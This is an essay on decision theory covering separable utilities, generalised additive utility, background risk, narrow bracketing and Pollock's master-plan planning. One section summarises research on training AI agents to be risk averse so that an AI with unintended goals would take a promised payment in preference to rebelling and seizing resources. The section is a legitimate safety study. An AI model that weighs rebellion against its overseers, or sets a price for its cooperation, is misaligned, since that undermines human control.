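These reversals are all consistent with maximising expected utility. In the charger example, the robot can assign one number to each complete combination: 14 for P2+P3, 12 for P1+P3, 10 for P1, 8 for P2, 5 for P3 and 0 for doing nothing. If the charger is broken, its best option is P1, so it goes to office 1. If the charger works, its best option is P2+P3, so it goes to office 2. If the charger works but office 2 is closed to deliveries, it chooses P1+P3. The same utility function accounts for all three choices, and the order contains no cycle.

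Which office is better depends on the battery. The robot that chooses office 1, then recharges and ends up with 12, has mistakenly treated the delivery as separable from the battery. This doesn't show that its preferences over complete combinations are incoherent.

### Whether a finer description can restore separability

Perhaps the robot's preferences only seem non-separable because "office 1" and "office 2" are the wrong parts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that if an agent's preferences over some list of attributes are not separable, the list may not represent all its basic desires. The robot has no basic desire to visit a particular office. It wants to deliver the copy, charge its battery and save effort. If a delivery is worth 12 and a charged battery 8, its plans look like this:

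| Plan | Delivery | Charge | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 12 | 0 | −2 | 10 |
| P2 | 12 | 0 | −4 | 8 |
| P3 | 0 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| P1+P3 | 12 | 8 | −8 | 12 |
| P2+P3 | 12 | 8 | −6 | 14 |

The total is now a sum of three separable parts, but the robot still can't choose an office separately from deciding whether to recharge. Effort depends on the whole plan, so the robot can't work out which office will take less effort until it knows whether it will recharge.

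This treatment doesn't work for some preferences. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, someone cares only about the pleasure of four people and prefers them to have equal amounts. For this person, raising one of the four from 2 to 8 is an improvement if the other three are at 8, but makes things worse if they are at 2. Adding "equality" as an attribute might make it possible to represent the preferences as a sum again, but equality belongs to the group rather than to any one person. It also can't vary while the four levels of pleasure stay the same, so the attributes can no longer be combined freely.

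Treating each whole as a single part always removes the problem, because there are then no other parts for its value to depend on. But this gives up the main advantage of separability, which is that far fewer values have to be specified. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of answers, and each may need its own number. If the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its answers, 20 numbers are enough, two for each question. For Pollock's 300 plans, the corresponding figures are about 10^90 and 600.

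Weirich argues that rationality requires basic desires to be separable. On his view, if realising a desire for health has more weight than realising a desire for wisdom, it should have more weight whatever other basic desires the agent realises. However, his theory concerns ideal agents with unlimited cognitive powers. Even if he is right, separable desires don't make local plans separable, as the robot's table shows.

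### Sums over small groups

Between a separate number for every whole and a separate number for every part, there is a compromise called generalised additive utility. Its usual form is

U(x) = Σ u_S(x_S),

where x is a complete combination, each S is a group of parts, and u_S depends only on the parts in that group. The groups may overlap. If every group contains one part, this is an ordinary additive utility function. If one group contains all the parts, it can be any utility function at all.

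Suppose the office robot can also collect the post. This is normally worth 3, but the post room is near the charger, so it is worth 4 if the robot also recharges. Collecting the post has no effect on the delivery. The total can then take the form

f(delivery, battery) + g(battery, post).

Once the robot has decided whether to recharge, it can choose an office without considering the post. Bacchus and Grove call the corresponding property of utility functions conditional additive independence. They state that two groups of parts have this property, given a third group, exactly when the utility function is a sum of this form.

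This partly answers Morton's question about which other actions an agent should consider when it evaluates a plan. When choosing an office, the robot needs to consider the battery. If it hasn't decided whether to recharge, it may also need to consider the post, because the post affects whether recharging is worthwhile. It doesn't need to consider the plants if watering them doesn't interact with any of the other errands.

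If ten yes-or-no questions form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, there are nine groups of two, with four numbers in each, so the agent needs 36 numbers instead of 1,024. If most of the questions interact with most of the others, the groups become large and the saving disappears.

However, the numbers for one group are not the values of local plans. The 5 for recharging can go into either f or g without changing the total. For office 1, f is 12 with recharging and 10 without if the 5 goes into f, but 7 and 10 if it goes into g. So you can't tell from f alone whether the robot should recharge. But once recharging is settled, f gives the right order of the offices either way, 14 to 12 or 9 to 7. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) show in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* that this freedom makes it harder to find out someone's utilities by asking about one group at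 a time.

Do, Benton and colleagues (2007) built two planners that use generalised additive utility, iPUD and SPUDS. In *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, they observed that earlier work on planners that could leave some goals unachieved had assumed that the values of goals add up. Their planners instead allow a separate number for each group of goals. For the rover, the image of site B could have a utility of 5, the sample 3, and the pair an additional 4. The best plan has the highest net benefit, which is the total utility of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. iPUD turns the search for this plan into an integer-programming problem and can guarantee the best plan within a limited number of time steps. SPUDS searches forward from the initial state and scales much better.

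Russell and Holden's planner instead translates the problem into logical clauses with penalties for violating them, and a general-purpose solver looks for the smallest total penalty. In some domains it solved two to three times as many problems as their own version of iPUD, while in others it did worse by a smaller margin. They took the planning problems from past competitions but generated the costs and utilities at random. The experiment therefore compares the methods' speed and is not evidence that real agents' goals fall into small groups.

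Benton distinguishes dependencies between the values of goals from dependencies between the costs of achieving them. Cost dependencies arise when one action serves several goals or when actions conflict, as they do in the charger example. A generalised sum over goals represents only the value dependencies. The planner still has to construct plans to work out the costs, and it compares those plans as wholes.

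Someone also has to specify the groups and their numbers. Estlin and Gaines point out in *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals* that the same combination of goals may raise a goal's utility in one problem and lower it in another. The designer of a rover that keeps acquiring new goals can't supply all these numbers in advance.

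## Unrelated plans and attitudes to risk

In the office example, adding the same plan to both options reversed the agent's preference because the plans affected one another, as when the only charger was next to office 2. The preference can also reverse when the added plan has no effect on the others, if the agent's utility is not proportional to its total gain.

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the total money it earns from its plans. One contract pays 30 for certain, and a competing contract has an even chance of paying 100 or nothing. The agent can also do a job in another town that pays 100 for certain. This job doesn't change the odds or payments of either contract.

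| | Sure 30 | Even chance of 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract by itself | √30 = 5.48 | 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5.00 |
| Contract and the job | √130 = 11.40 | 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √200 = 12.07 |

Without the job, the agent prefers the sure 30. With the job, it prefers the gamble.

The square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens. If the agent has no other income, it loses a lot of utility when the gamble fails. With another 100 coming in, it can't end up with less than 100, and the curve between 100 and 200 is close to a straight line. The gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount the agent considers exactly as good, rises from 25 to 45.7. The sure 30 lies between these figures, so the agent switches from preferring the sure 30 to preferring the gamble.

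A job that pays very little would have the same effect. The agent is indifferent between the contracts if the job pays 1.25, and prefers the gamble if it pays 2. The effect also occurs if the job is risky. If a separate coin toss decides whether the job pays 200 or nothing, the sure 30 with the job has an expected utility of 10.32, and the gamble with the job has 10.37.

The condition for a reversal is the same as it was for the charger. Let P1 be the sure 30, P2 the gamble and P3 the job, which is worth √100 = 10 by itself. Then

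I(P1, P3) = 11.40 − 5.48 − 10 = −4.08,

I(P2, P3) = 12.07 − 5.00 − 10 = −2.93.

The difference is 1.15, which is more than the original gap of 0.48. So plans that have nothing to do with each other in the world can still interact through the agent's utility function. An agent that assumes unrelated plans don't interact is making an assumption about its own attitude to risk, as well as about the plans.

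As with the charger, the preferences are coherent, but the agent can't tell which contract is better until it knows what else it will earn.

### Linear and exponential utility

Two kinds of utility function never produce this reversal. Let X and Y be the amounts that two competing plans bring in, let Z be the amount from an unrelated plan, independent of both, and let E[...] stand for the probability-weighted average. The proof takes one line for each kind:

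Linear, u(x) = x: E[u(X+Z)] = E[u(X)] + E[Z].

Exponential, u(x) = −e^(−αx) with α > 0: E[u(X+Z)] = E[u(X)] × E[e^(−αZ)].

The same lines hold with Y in place of X. The unrelated plan therefore shifts both sides by the same amount under linear utility, and multiplies them by the same positive number under exponential utility. Neither operation can change which side is larger, as long as that number is finite.

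An agent with this exponential utility function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so its attitude to a gamble stays the same however rich it is. The coefficient α measures how cautious it is. With α = 0.02, the sure 30 has a utility of −0.549 and the gamble −0.568, so the agent takes the sure 30, as the square-root agent did. Adding the sure 100 from the job multiplies both utilities by e^(−2) = 0.135, which gives −0.074 and −0.077, so the agent still takes the sure 30.

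This protection depends on Z being independent. Suppose the job instead pays 100 exactly when the gamble pays nothing, and nothing when the gamble pays 100. The gamble and the job together then pay 100 for certain, with a utility of −0.135. The sure 30 and the job together pay either 30 or 130, with an expected utility of −0.312. The CARA agent now prefers the gamble, because the job pays whenever the gamble doesn't. An agent with linear utility would prefer the gamble with or without the job, because its average payoff is higher.

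### How much an unrelated risk can change

Some unrelated additions make one option better for almost every agent, whatever its attitude to risk. This result uses first-order stochastic dominance, where one prospect dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching each threshold and a higher chance of reaching some threshold. Any agent that prefers more to less should choose the dominant prospect.

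The gamble gives a better chance than the sure 30 of reaching 50 but a worse chance of reaching 20, so neither option dominates the other. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if X has a higher mean than Y, there is some Z, independent of both, such that X+Z dominates Y+Z. The gamble has a mean of 50, so there is an unrelated risk that, when added to both options, makes the gamble better than the sure 30 at every threshold.

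Comparing the chances of reaching each threshold shows roughly why. Between 0 and 30, the gamble's chance is lower by 0.5, a total deficit of 0.5 × 30 = 15. Between 30 and 100, its chance is higher by 0.5, a total surplus of 0.5 × 70 = 35. The surplus exceeds the deficit by 20, which is the difference between the means. Adding an independent risk replaces the difference at each threshold with a weighted average of the differences around it. If the risk is spread out enough for the weights to be nearly equal, the surplus outweighs the deficit.

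This is hard to achieve at every threshold, because no probability distribution is perfectly flat. A normal distribution fails however wide it is, because far below its centre the height of its curve changes so steeply that nearly all the weight falls on the thresholds where the gamble is behind. Pomatto and colleagues solve this by taking a wide normal distribution and adding further random terms with a small probability, which thickens its tails.

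The required risk is large compared with the gambles, but not absurdly so. An unrelated risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 dominate getting nothing for certain. For an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, the figure is $4,551. Pomatto and colleagues compare these amounts with the risks that people already face from unemployment or house prices. They also show that, for any finite list of gambles with different means (and no extremely thick tails of their own), a single unrelated risk can make each gamble dominate all those with lower means.

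An agent with many uncertain plans carries background risk, so it may have reason to be much less cautious about each plan than if that plan were its only one. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable background risk exists, not that the agent's other plans create one.

### Why exponential utility is no exception

These results seem to conflict. If some unrelated risk makes the gamble dominant, every agent that prefers more to less should take the gamble once it bears that risk. But the CARA agent with α = 0.02 was supposed to keep preferring the sure 30 whatever independent plan it added.

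The conflict disappears because E[e^(−αZ)] is infinite for the risks that the theorem needs. The CARA agent's expected utility is then minus infinity whichever contract it takes, so it can't rank them. If E[e^(−αZ)] were finite, the agent would still prefer the sure 30, so the gamble couldn't be dominant. Pomatto and colleagues use essentially this argument to show that the added risk must have thick tails.

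Some ordinary distributions count as "thick". Suppose the unrelated plan's losses follow an exponential distribution with mean m, in which larger losses become steadily less likely. Then E[e^(−αZ)] equals 1/(1 − αm) if αm is less than 1, and is infinite otherwise. With α = 0.02, an average loss of 50 or more makes it infinite. If the agent's losses are capped, however, the expectation is finite and the unrelated plan does not change the CARA agent's order.

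Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, work out what else is possible when every prospect has a highest and a lowest outcome. They look for all the ways of assigning a certainty equivalent to such prospects that satisfy two conditions:

- Monotonicity: if X dominates Y, the number for X is at least as high as the number for Y.
- Additivity: if X and Y are independent, the number for X+Y is the sum of their separate numbers.

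An agent needs an additive measure to ignore unrelated plans, because adding Z then raises the number assigned to every option by the same amount. Variance is additive, although it is not monotone. The median is monotone but not additive. For example, a ticket with a 40% chance of paying 100 has a median payoff of 0, but two independent tickets together have a median of 100, because there is a 64% chance that at least one pays.

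The certainty equivalent of a CARA agent meets both conditions. In the notation of Mu and colleagues, it is

K_a(X) = (1/a) ln E[e^(aX)],

where a is minus the coefficient of risk aversion, so that a positive a describes an agent that likes risk. As a approaches 0, K_a approaches the mean, and at the two extremes it becomes the worst and the best possible outcome. Averages of these numbers meet the conditions too. An agent could, for example, value the gamble at the average of its mean, 50, and its certainty equivalent for α = 0.02, 28.3, which is about 39. The theorem is that there are no other cases. Every monotone additive rule is a weighted average of the K_a.

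An agent that maximises expected utility can use only a single K_a, because a mixture of different K_a violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. Its utility function must therefore be linear or exponential. With any other utility function, some unrelated plan will reverse one of the agent's comparisons.

Allowing thick-tailed prospects also rules out the exponential functions, because each K_a other than the mean becomes infinite for some of these prospects. Pomatto and colleagues show that the mean is then the only monotone additive rule, even if all the prospects have a finite mean, variance and higher moments. *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (2019) contains a similar result for prospects with even thicker tails. Dropping the restriction to independent plans has the same effect. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) proves that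 the mean is the only monotone rule that adds up for dependent prospects as well as independent ones.

Adding even a bounded independent gamble to two options can make one dominate the other when neither did before. In an example from Mu and colleagues, X pays 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, while Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.6 and 0.4. X does not dominate Y, because Y has a 35% chance of reaching 0.05 and X has only 33%. But if the agent adds an independent coin toss that wins or loses 0.2 to both, X dominates, because it is at least as likely as Y to reach any threshold.

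This requires every CARA agent, cautious or reckless, to prefer X to Y. A sufficiently cautious one prefers the sure 30 to the gamble, so no bounded addition can make the gamble dominant.

### Narrow bracketing

Judging a local plan as if the agent had no others is an example of what economists call narrow bracketing: deciding each choice by itself, without regard to the other choices it will be combined with. For an agent with square-root utility, this can be an outright mistake. Suppose it faces two choices at the same time:

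- 26 for certain, or an even chance of 0 or 100;
- 145 for certain, or an even chance of 100 or 200.

Taken by itself, the gamble between 0 and 100 has a certainty equivalent of 25, so the agent takes the 26. The gamble between 100 and 200 has a certainty equivalent of 145.7, so the agent gambles rather than take the 145. Its total is therefore 126 or 226, with equal chances. The opposite choices would have given it 145 or 245, also with equal chances, which is 19 more whichever way the coin lands. If the agent had compared all four combinations, it would have taken both gambles.

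*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that any narrow bracketer that doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent choices with two options each.

The proof uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's mean minus its certainty equivalent, or how much the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. For the square-root agent, the premium is 50 − 25 = 25 for the gamble between 0 and 100, but only 150 − 145.7 = 4.3 for the one between 100 and 200. The agent will therefore give up almost 25 on average to avoid a risk in one choice, yet accept the same risk in another for an average gain of little more than 4.3. Someone who chose the right sure amounts could make it lose nearly the whole difference of 20.7. The same construction works whenever adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble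 changes its premium.

This argument assumes only complete preferences, a preference for more over less, and a certainty equivalent for every gamble, so the agent need not maximise expected utility. For expected-utility maximisers, Rabin and Weizsäcker prove a stronger result about agents that give some weight to the total and some to each choice separately. If the utility function is smooth and not of the CARA form, any weight on the separate choices, however small, can lead to a dominated combination.

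A CARA agent, by contrast, can safely bracket narrowly when its choices are independent, because it would choose the same options if it considered everything together. Mu and colleagues extend this to preferences that don't fit expected utility. They show that, given continuity and a preference for more, a narrow bracketer never chooses a dominated combination from independent choices if and only if its certainty equivalents are monotone and additive.

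The result also applies to an organisation whose members decide separately, such as a bank with one employee trading futures and another choosing insurance for the building. Unless both employees follow the same rule, the bank can end up with a worse combination than another it could have had. Suppose the first has CARA with α = 0.02 and the second has CARA with α = 0.01. The first will take a sure 30 over an even chance of 0 or 100. The second values an identical gamble at 38 and will take it over a sure 37. The bank gets 30 plus a gamble, but if each had chosen the other option, it would have had 37 plus an identical gamble. An AI agent built from several planning modules, each with its own attitude to risk, would have the same problem.

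### Experiments on people

Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments start from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In the version with small stakes, participants make two choices, knowing that the results will be added together:

- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining £10;
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so they pick A and D. A and D together give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better in either case. In the original study, 60% of participants chose A and D when the stakes were small and real, and 73% did so when the stakes were large and hypothetical.

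Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated this in a laboratory at University College London with 190 people, mostly students. They told participants a day in advance that they would receive £22 for attending, so that losses would feel more like losses of their own money. Each person saw only one version of the problem. In one version, participants chose directly among the four combined results instead of making two separate choices.

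| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, paid | 53 | 28% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Stakes 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Small stakes, paid, results already combined | 45 | 0% |

Paying participants made no significant difference. Combining the results for them eliminated the mistake. This is strong evidence that they had not combined the results themselves, because anyone who added up the payments would have faced the same decision in both versions.

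A representative sample of the US population also faced hypothetical choices, with 1,130 participants in the main analysis. In the dollar version of the same problem, 66% chose the dominated combination when the choices were separate, compared with 6% when the results were combined. In three new problems with 50/50 gambles, between 40% and 50% of people chose the dominated combination, which cost an average of $50 or $75.

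One new problem produced a result that narrow bracketing cannot explain. The dominated combination was an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, and the better one was an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Even when the survey displayed these combinations side by side, so that people had nothing left to combine, 29% chose the worse one. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

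About 89% of people bracket narrowly, according to an estimate from the survey. The estimate comes from a statistical model that makes the strong assumption that everyone has the same utility function, but it hardly changed when the model allowed narrow and broad bracketers to have different ones. A comparison of two versions of the survey, which offered the same combinations but separated them differently, showed that at most a third of the choices could have come from broad bracketers who prefer more to less, however much their attitudes to risk varied. People with better mathematical skills were not significantly more likely to bracket broadly, so difficulty with the arithmetic is probably not the main reason people bracket narrowly.

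### Language models

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models choose dominated combinations from pairs of gambles like these. The nearest experiment, in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), adapts a different Tversky and Kahneman question about narrow framing. Its instructions tell the model to treat the two scenarios as completely separate, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would combine them unprompted.

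*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes many cases in which models seem to treat the amount of a good as its utility, which would make them close to risk neutral. A risk-neutral model would choose correctly even if it bracketed narrowly. But the paper's tests mostly used gambles with even odds, and a model could be risk neutral about those and still be cautious or reckless about a small chance of an extreme result.

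### Training AI agents to have constant absolute risk aversion

Some researchers want to make AI agents risk averse. The research organisation Forethought sets out the case in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). An AI with goals that its developers did not intend might try to seize resources by rebelling. If it were risk neutral and had a 50% chance of success, it would cooperate only in exchange for more than half of what it could win. A risk-averse AI might settle for a modest payment that it was more likely to receive.

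Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with an AI's wealth defined to include the present value of its future payments. In the main example, the risk-aversion coefficient α is 0.01 per dollar, rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI believes humans are 51% likely to pay what they promise. An offer of about $394 is then enough for the AI to cooperate. The same offer works however much the AI already owns, because the AI does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer, as it would if its utility were the square root of its wealth.

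Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, point out that CARA is also easy to reward accurately during training, because the right choice doesn't depend on the agent's current resources or on what it expects to receive later. With square-root utility, a trainer who saw an agent take the sure 30 over the gamble would need to know whether the agent had more than 1.25 from elsewhere before deciding whether to reward it.

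This stability requires the agent to have some strange preferences about large sums. For α = 0.01, an even chance of 0 or W dollars has a certainty equivalent below 100 × ln 2 = $69.31, however large W is. The agent would turn down an even chance of a billion dollars for a sure $70. Forethought concedes that such choices may seem silly, but argues that an AI's attitude to risk need not seem sensible to people. It also considers an α 10,000 times smaller, which would make an AI close to risk neutral for gambles of around $1,000 but raise the payment needed to prevent rebellion to about $3.94 million.

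Experiments suggest that training can make language models more risk-averse. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on choices with low stakes and then tested it on choices with astronomically high ones. The model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2.45% of the time before training and between 46% and 67% of the time afterwards, depending on the training method.

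Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula with α = 0.01, and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in front of them. They then changed the form of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On two of the models, the best character-trained versions chose the CARA option 90% and 95% of the time on average, while versions trained directly on sample gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. On the other two, the direct methods did as well or better. One of the character-trained models was also too cautious on every gamble close to the point of indifference.

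If excessive caution were only a higher α, it would not make an agent's preferences unstable under merging. Stability depends on whether a model's choices stay the same when it gains something from an unrelated plan, which a high rate of safe choices does not show. A more direct test would be to offer a model the same two options with and without an independent gain, and vary the size of that gain.

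Even an AI with exact CARA should not consider its plans separately if their results are correlated. Suppose a developer promises $100 for each of two jobs, and the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of being paid for each. It could instead have $37 for certain for each job. With α = 0.01, the AI values each promise at $38, so it accepts both. If the two payments were independent, this would be right, because together the promises would be worth $76 to it and the sure payments only $74. But a developer that breaks one promise may well break the other. If it will either keep both or break both, the AI has an even chance of $200 or nothing, which it values at less than $57.

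## Judging a plan by what it adds to the plans already adopted

An agent that judges each plan as if it had no others will sometimes choose wrongly, because one plan can change what another is worth. Pollock proposes that the agent ask how much a new plan would add to the value of the plans it has already adopted. Under this theory, which he calls locally global planning, the agent constructs local plans but evaluates them by their effect on its plans as a whole.

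### The master plan and marginal expected value

An agent's master plan merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It is far smaller than a universal plan because it covers only the circumstances mentioned in those plans. Pollock holds that an agent can compare master plans by expected value, even though it can't compare local plans that way.

The marginal expected value of a local plan P is the difference that adding it makes to the master plan M:

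MEV(P, M) = EV(M+P) − EV(M).

How much a local plan P adds depends on the master plan M. When the only charger is next to office 2, delivering to office 1 adds 10 to an empty master plan and delivering to office 2 adds 8. If the robot already plans to recharge, which is worth 5, delivering to office 1 raises the total to 12, a gain of 7, and delivering to office 2 raises it to 14, a gain of 9. Office 2 is then the better choice. Pollock therefore holds that one local plan can be better than another only relative to a master plan.

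Sometimes an agent can improve its master plan only by giving something up. Pollock describes a robot truck that has planned to buy fuel at one station and then learns of a cheaper one. Going to both would be pointless, because it can fill its tank only once, so it has to drop the first plan when it adopts the second. He therefore extends the definition to a change C, which may delete several local plans and add several others. If MΔC is the master plan that results,

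MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M).

Pollock's rule is that it is rational to make a change if and only if its marginal expected value is positive.

### Running the loop

An agent that follows the rule repeats a short procedure:

1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Choose a possible change.
3. Try to calculate its marginal expected value.
4. If this is positive, make the change. Otherwise, leave the master plan as it is.
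5. Go back to step 2.

In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) described decision-making as a process that doesn't terminate and has no precise target. When the agent has to act, it acts on the best master plan it has found so far.

In the office with the charger next to office 2, the loop might run like this:

| Change considered | Value before | Value after | Marginal expected value | Does the robot make it? |
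|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add P1 (office 1) | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Add P3 (recharge) | 10 | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| Add P2 (office 2) | 12 | 12 | 0 | No |
| Replace P1 with P2 | 12 | 14 | 2 | Yes |

In the third row, visiting both offices is worth 6, and recharging adds another 6 because the robot finishes next to the charger, so the total is still 12. In the fourth row, the robot gains 2 by deleting P1 and adding P2 at the same time. It would have lost 7 by deleting P1 alone and gained nothing by adding P2 alone, so a robot that considered only one plan at a time would not have found the improvement.

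Replacing one plan with one other is not always enough either. Suppose the truck driver has decided to carry the gold and the silver in one trip, which is worth 11. Replacing this plan with a trip for the gold alone lowers the value to 9, and a trip for the silver alone lowers it to 5. To raise the value to 14, the driver has to delete the combined trip and add both separate trips.

Considering every group of changes would take a great deal of computation. Suppose an agent has thought of 300 plans and adopted half of them. It can add or delete a single plan in 300 ways, replace one plan with another in 150 × 150 = 22,500 ways, and replace one plan with two others in 1,676,250 ways. With no limit on the size of a change, the agent would have to search the same 10^90 or so combinations that it could not search in the first place.

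Even one calculation may be too large if the agent evaluates the whole master plan from scratch. In 2000, Pollock thought a sophisticated agent might have adopted 1,000 local plans of ten steps each. BLACKBOX, one of the most advanced planning programs at that time, could find a plan of 105 steps.

Pollock proposes building each change around a newly constructed local plan. The agent looks for adopted plans that interfere with the new one, and considers modifying or deleting only those. When the robot thinks of P2, for example, it can notice that P1 makes a second copy pointless and try deleting P1. The truck case is harder because the new plan to carry the gold alone conflicts with the plan to carry both loads, but deleting the old plan leaves the silver behind and lowers the total value. The driver will find the better plan only by looking for another way to move the silver before giving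 up on the change.

### Why an abandoned master plan never returns

Suppose the robot's beliefs and utilities stay fixed, so that each possible master plan keeps the same expected value. Call the robot's successive master plans M0, M1, M2 and so on. The rule lets it move from one to the next only if the expected value rises, so

EV(M0) < EV(M1) < EV(M2) < …

The robot can never return to a master plan it has abandoned, because that plan would need a higher expected value than itself.

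This proof holds even where adding P3 reverses the ranking of P1 and P2, because it doesn't assume that the values of local plans add up or that any part of the master plan is separable from the rest. But it depends on the robot making only changes that bring a gain. If the robot also made changes worth 0, it could add P2 to P1+P3, remove it and add it again forever, since the master plan is worth 12 with or without P2.

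An agent can still readopt a local plan it has dropped, because the proof applies only to the master plan as a whole. In the original office, where recharging adds 5 to either delivery, a robot that has adopted P1 gains 3 by replacing it with P2+P3, and then another 2 by replacing P2 with P1. Each change improves its master plan, but the robot still turns round twice, as it did when it compared each plan with whatever competitors it had thought of. Pollock's remedy therefore doesn't fully remove the instability that one-sided merging caused.

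A master plan's expected value counts only what the agent has planned so far, so the value of P1 doesn't include the recharging that the robot is about to think of. The robot can avoid the detour by breaking the proposed change into parts. Replacing P1 with P2+P3 gains 3, but adding P3 to P1 gains 5, so the switch to office 2 loses 2. If the charger is next to office 2, the same replacement gains 4 and adding P3 to P1 gains only 2, so the switch is worthwhile. Pollock does recommend the larger gain when an agent is choosing which of two local plans to add, but his rule for changes requires only a positive gain.

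### Getting stuck, and starting again

Three local plans can be combined into eight possible master plans, so the robot can make at most seven changes before it stops. If it considers every possible change along the way, it will stop at the best master plan, because switching to that plan from any other brings a gain.

If an agent considers only some of the possible changes to its plans, the plans it ends up with may depend on which one it adopts first. A robot that can add plans but not remove them gets stuck at P1+P3, worth 12, if it adopts P1 first. If it adopts P3 first and then compares the offices, it picks office 2 and gets 14. A truck driver that can add one plan or replace one with another gets stuck at 11 if it first adopts the single trip for both loads. If it first adopts the trip for the gold, worth 9, it can add the trip for the silver and reach 14.

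When the number of possible master plans is unlimited, an agent may keep improving its plan forever and still do badly. If its successive changes gain 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, its total gain will never reach 2, even if a change it hasn't considered would gain 10. Pollock accepts that his theory doesn't guarantee a best plan. He doubts that there will usually be one, since an agent can probably improve any master plan that leaves questions open by settling a few more of them.

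New information can also bring back an abandoned master plan. If the robot has moved from P1 to P1+P3 and then to P2+P3, and learns that the charger is broken, its best master plan is P1 again. The proof still covers the changes the robot makes between pieces of new information. Carrying out a plan also interrupts the sequence, because completed plans drop out of the master plan and the agent usually learns something new along the way.

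### The four planning assumptions

Pollock needs a reason to expect that an agent can improve its master plan by working on small pieces of it. He bases this on four assumptions, each of which the agent may rely on until it has evidence against it in a particular case:

1. The agent's methods for constructing rough local plans normally produce plans with positive expected value.
2. The expected value of two merged plans is ordinarily the sum of their separate expected values.
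3. The agent can discover the exceptions to the second assumption with a feasible amount of reasoning.
4. When plans interfere, the agent can often repair them without planning again from scratch.

Goal-directed planning supports the first assumption. The agent picks a valuable state of affairs and works backwards through the steps needed to bring it about, until it reaches conditions that already hold. If it keeps track of each step's drawbacks, the resulting plan should usually be worth having. This method misses preparations for goals that the agent doesn't have yet, such as carrying a gun in tiger country in case a tiger appears. Pollock solves this by treating possible goals as if they were real, but discounting their value by the probability that they will arise. If a spare battery would be worth 20 to the robot when the charger fails, and the chance of failure is 10%, carrying the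 battery is worth 2, minus the effort.

The third assumption requires a search for interference between plans. Pollock distinguishes four kinds. One plan may change the probability that a step in another plan will have its intended effect, as when moving a heavy box drains the battery the robot needs to climb a ramp. It may undo that effect before the other plan can use it, as when the robot leaves a copy in a tray and then clears the tray on another errand. It may change the value of the other plan's goal, as when the robot recharges a battery that it is about to replace. Or the plans may share a step, so that the agent needs to do it only once. Pollock thinks that programs could look for interference by checking whether anything in the master plan would alter the probabilities and utilities used to evaluate the new plan, but he leaves open whether they could do this efficiently.

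The simplest way to repair the fourth assumption is to specify the order of the steps. Office 2 came out ahead, 14 to 10, because the robot moved the heavy box before it had to climb the ramp. If the robot instead delivers to office 1 first, and still has enough charge to move the box, the values add up to 10 + 6 = 16 and office 1 is ahead again.

A plan that leaves this order open has no obvious single value. In 2000 Pollock took the average over all possible orders, weighted by how likely the agent was to follow each. In 2006 he took the lowest value instead, arguing that an agent that knows some orders are worse should rule them out. For the box and office 1, the average is 13 if both orders are equally likely, and the lowest value is 10. Both figures are below the 14 for office 2, so the robot has to fix the order before it compares the offices. Reordering can't remove all interference,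 though. It won't help if the robot must make the extra trip across the building to the charger whichever errand comes first.

### Do the values of merged plans add up?

Most of the saving comes from the second assumption, which lets the agent estimate the value of the master plan by adding up the values of its local plans. When the agent finds that some of them interfere, it merges just those plans, evaluates the result directly and adds that value to the values of the rest. This is like a utility function that sums over small groups, except that the agent discovers the groups as it goes.

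Pollock defends the assumption separately for probabilities and for utilities. He argues that an agent should expect a further fact to make no difference to a probability unless it has reason to think otherwise. For utilities, he treats the value of a state of affairs as something the state causes. We normally presume that unrelated events don't affect each other, so he says we should also presume that one state of affairs doesn't change how much value another produces. He adds that if values changed too often with their context, an agent couldn't calculate the value of anything complex, and decision-theoretic reasoning would be impossible.

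This last argument shows that the assumption would be very useful, but that isn't evidence that it is true. The argument from unrelated events is better, but a single agent's plans are rarely completely unrelated, because they share its time, battery and location. If the robot has an eight-hour shift and ten errands that each take an hour, the values of the first eight may add up, but additivity fails for the ninth and tenth.

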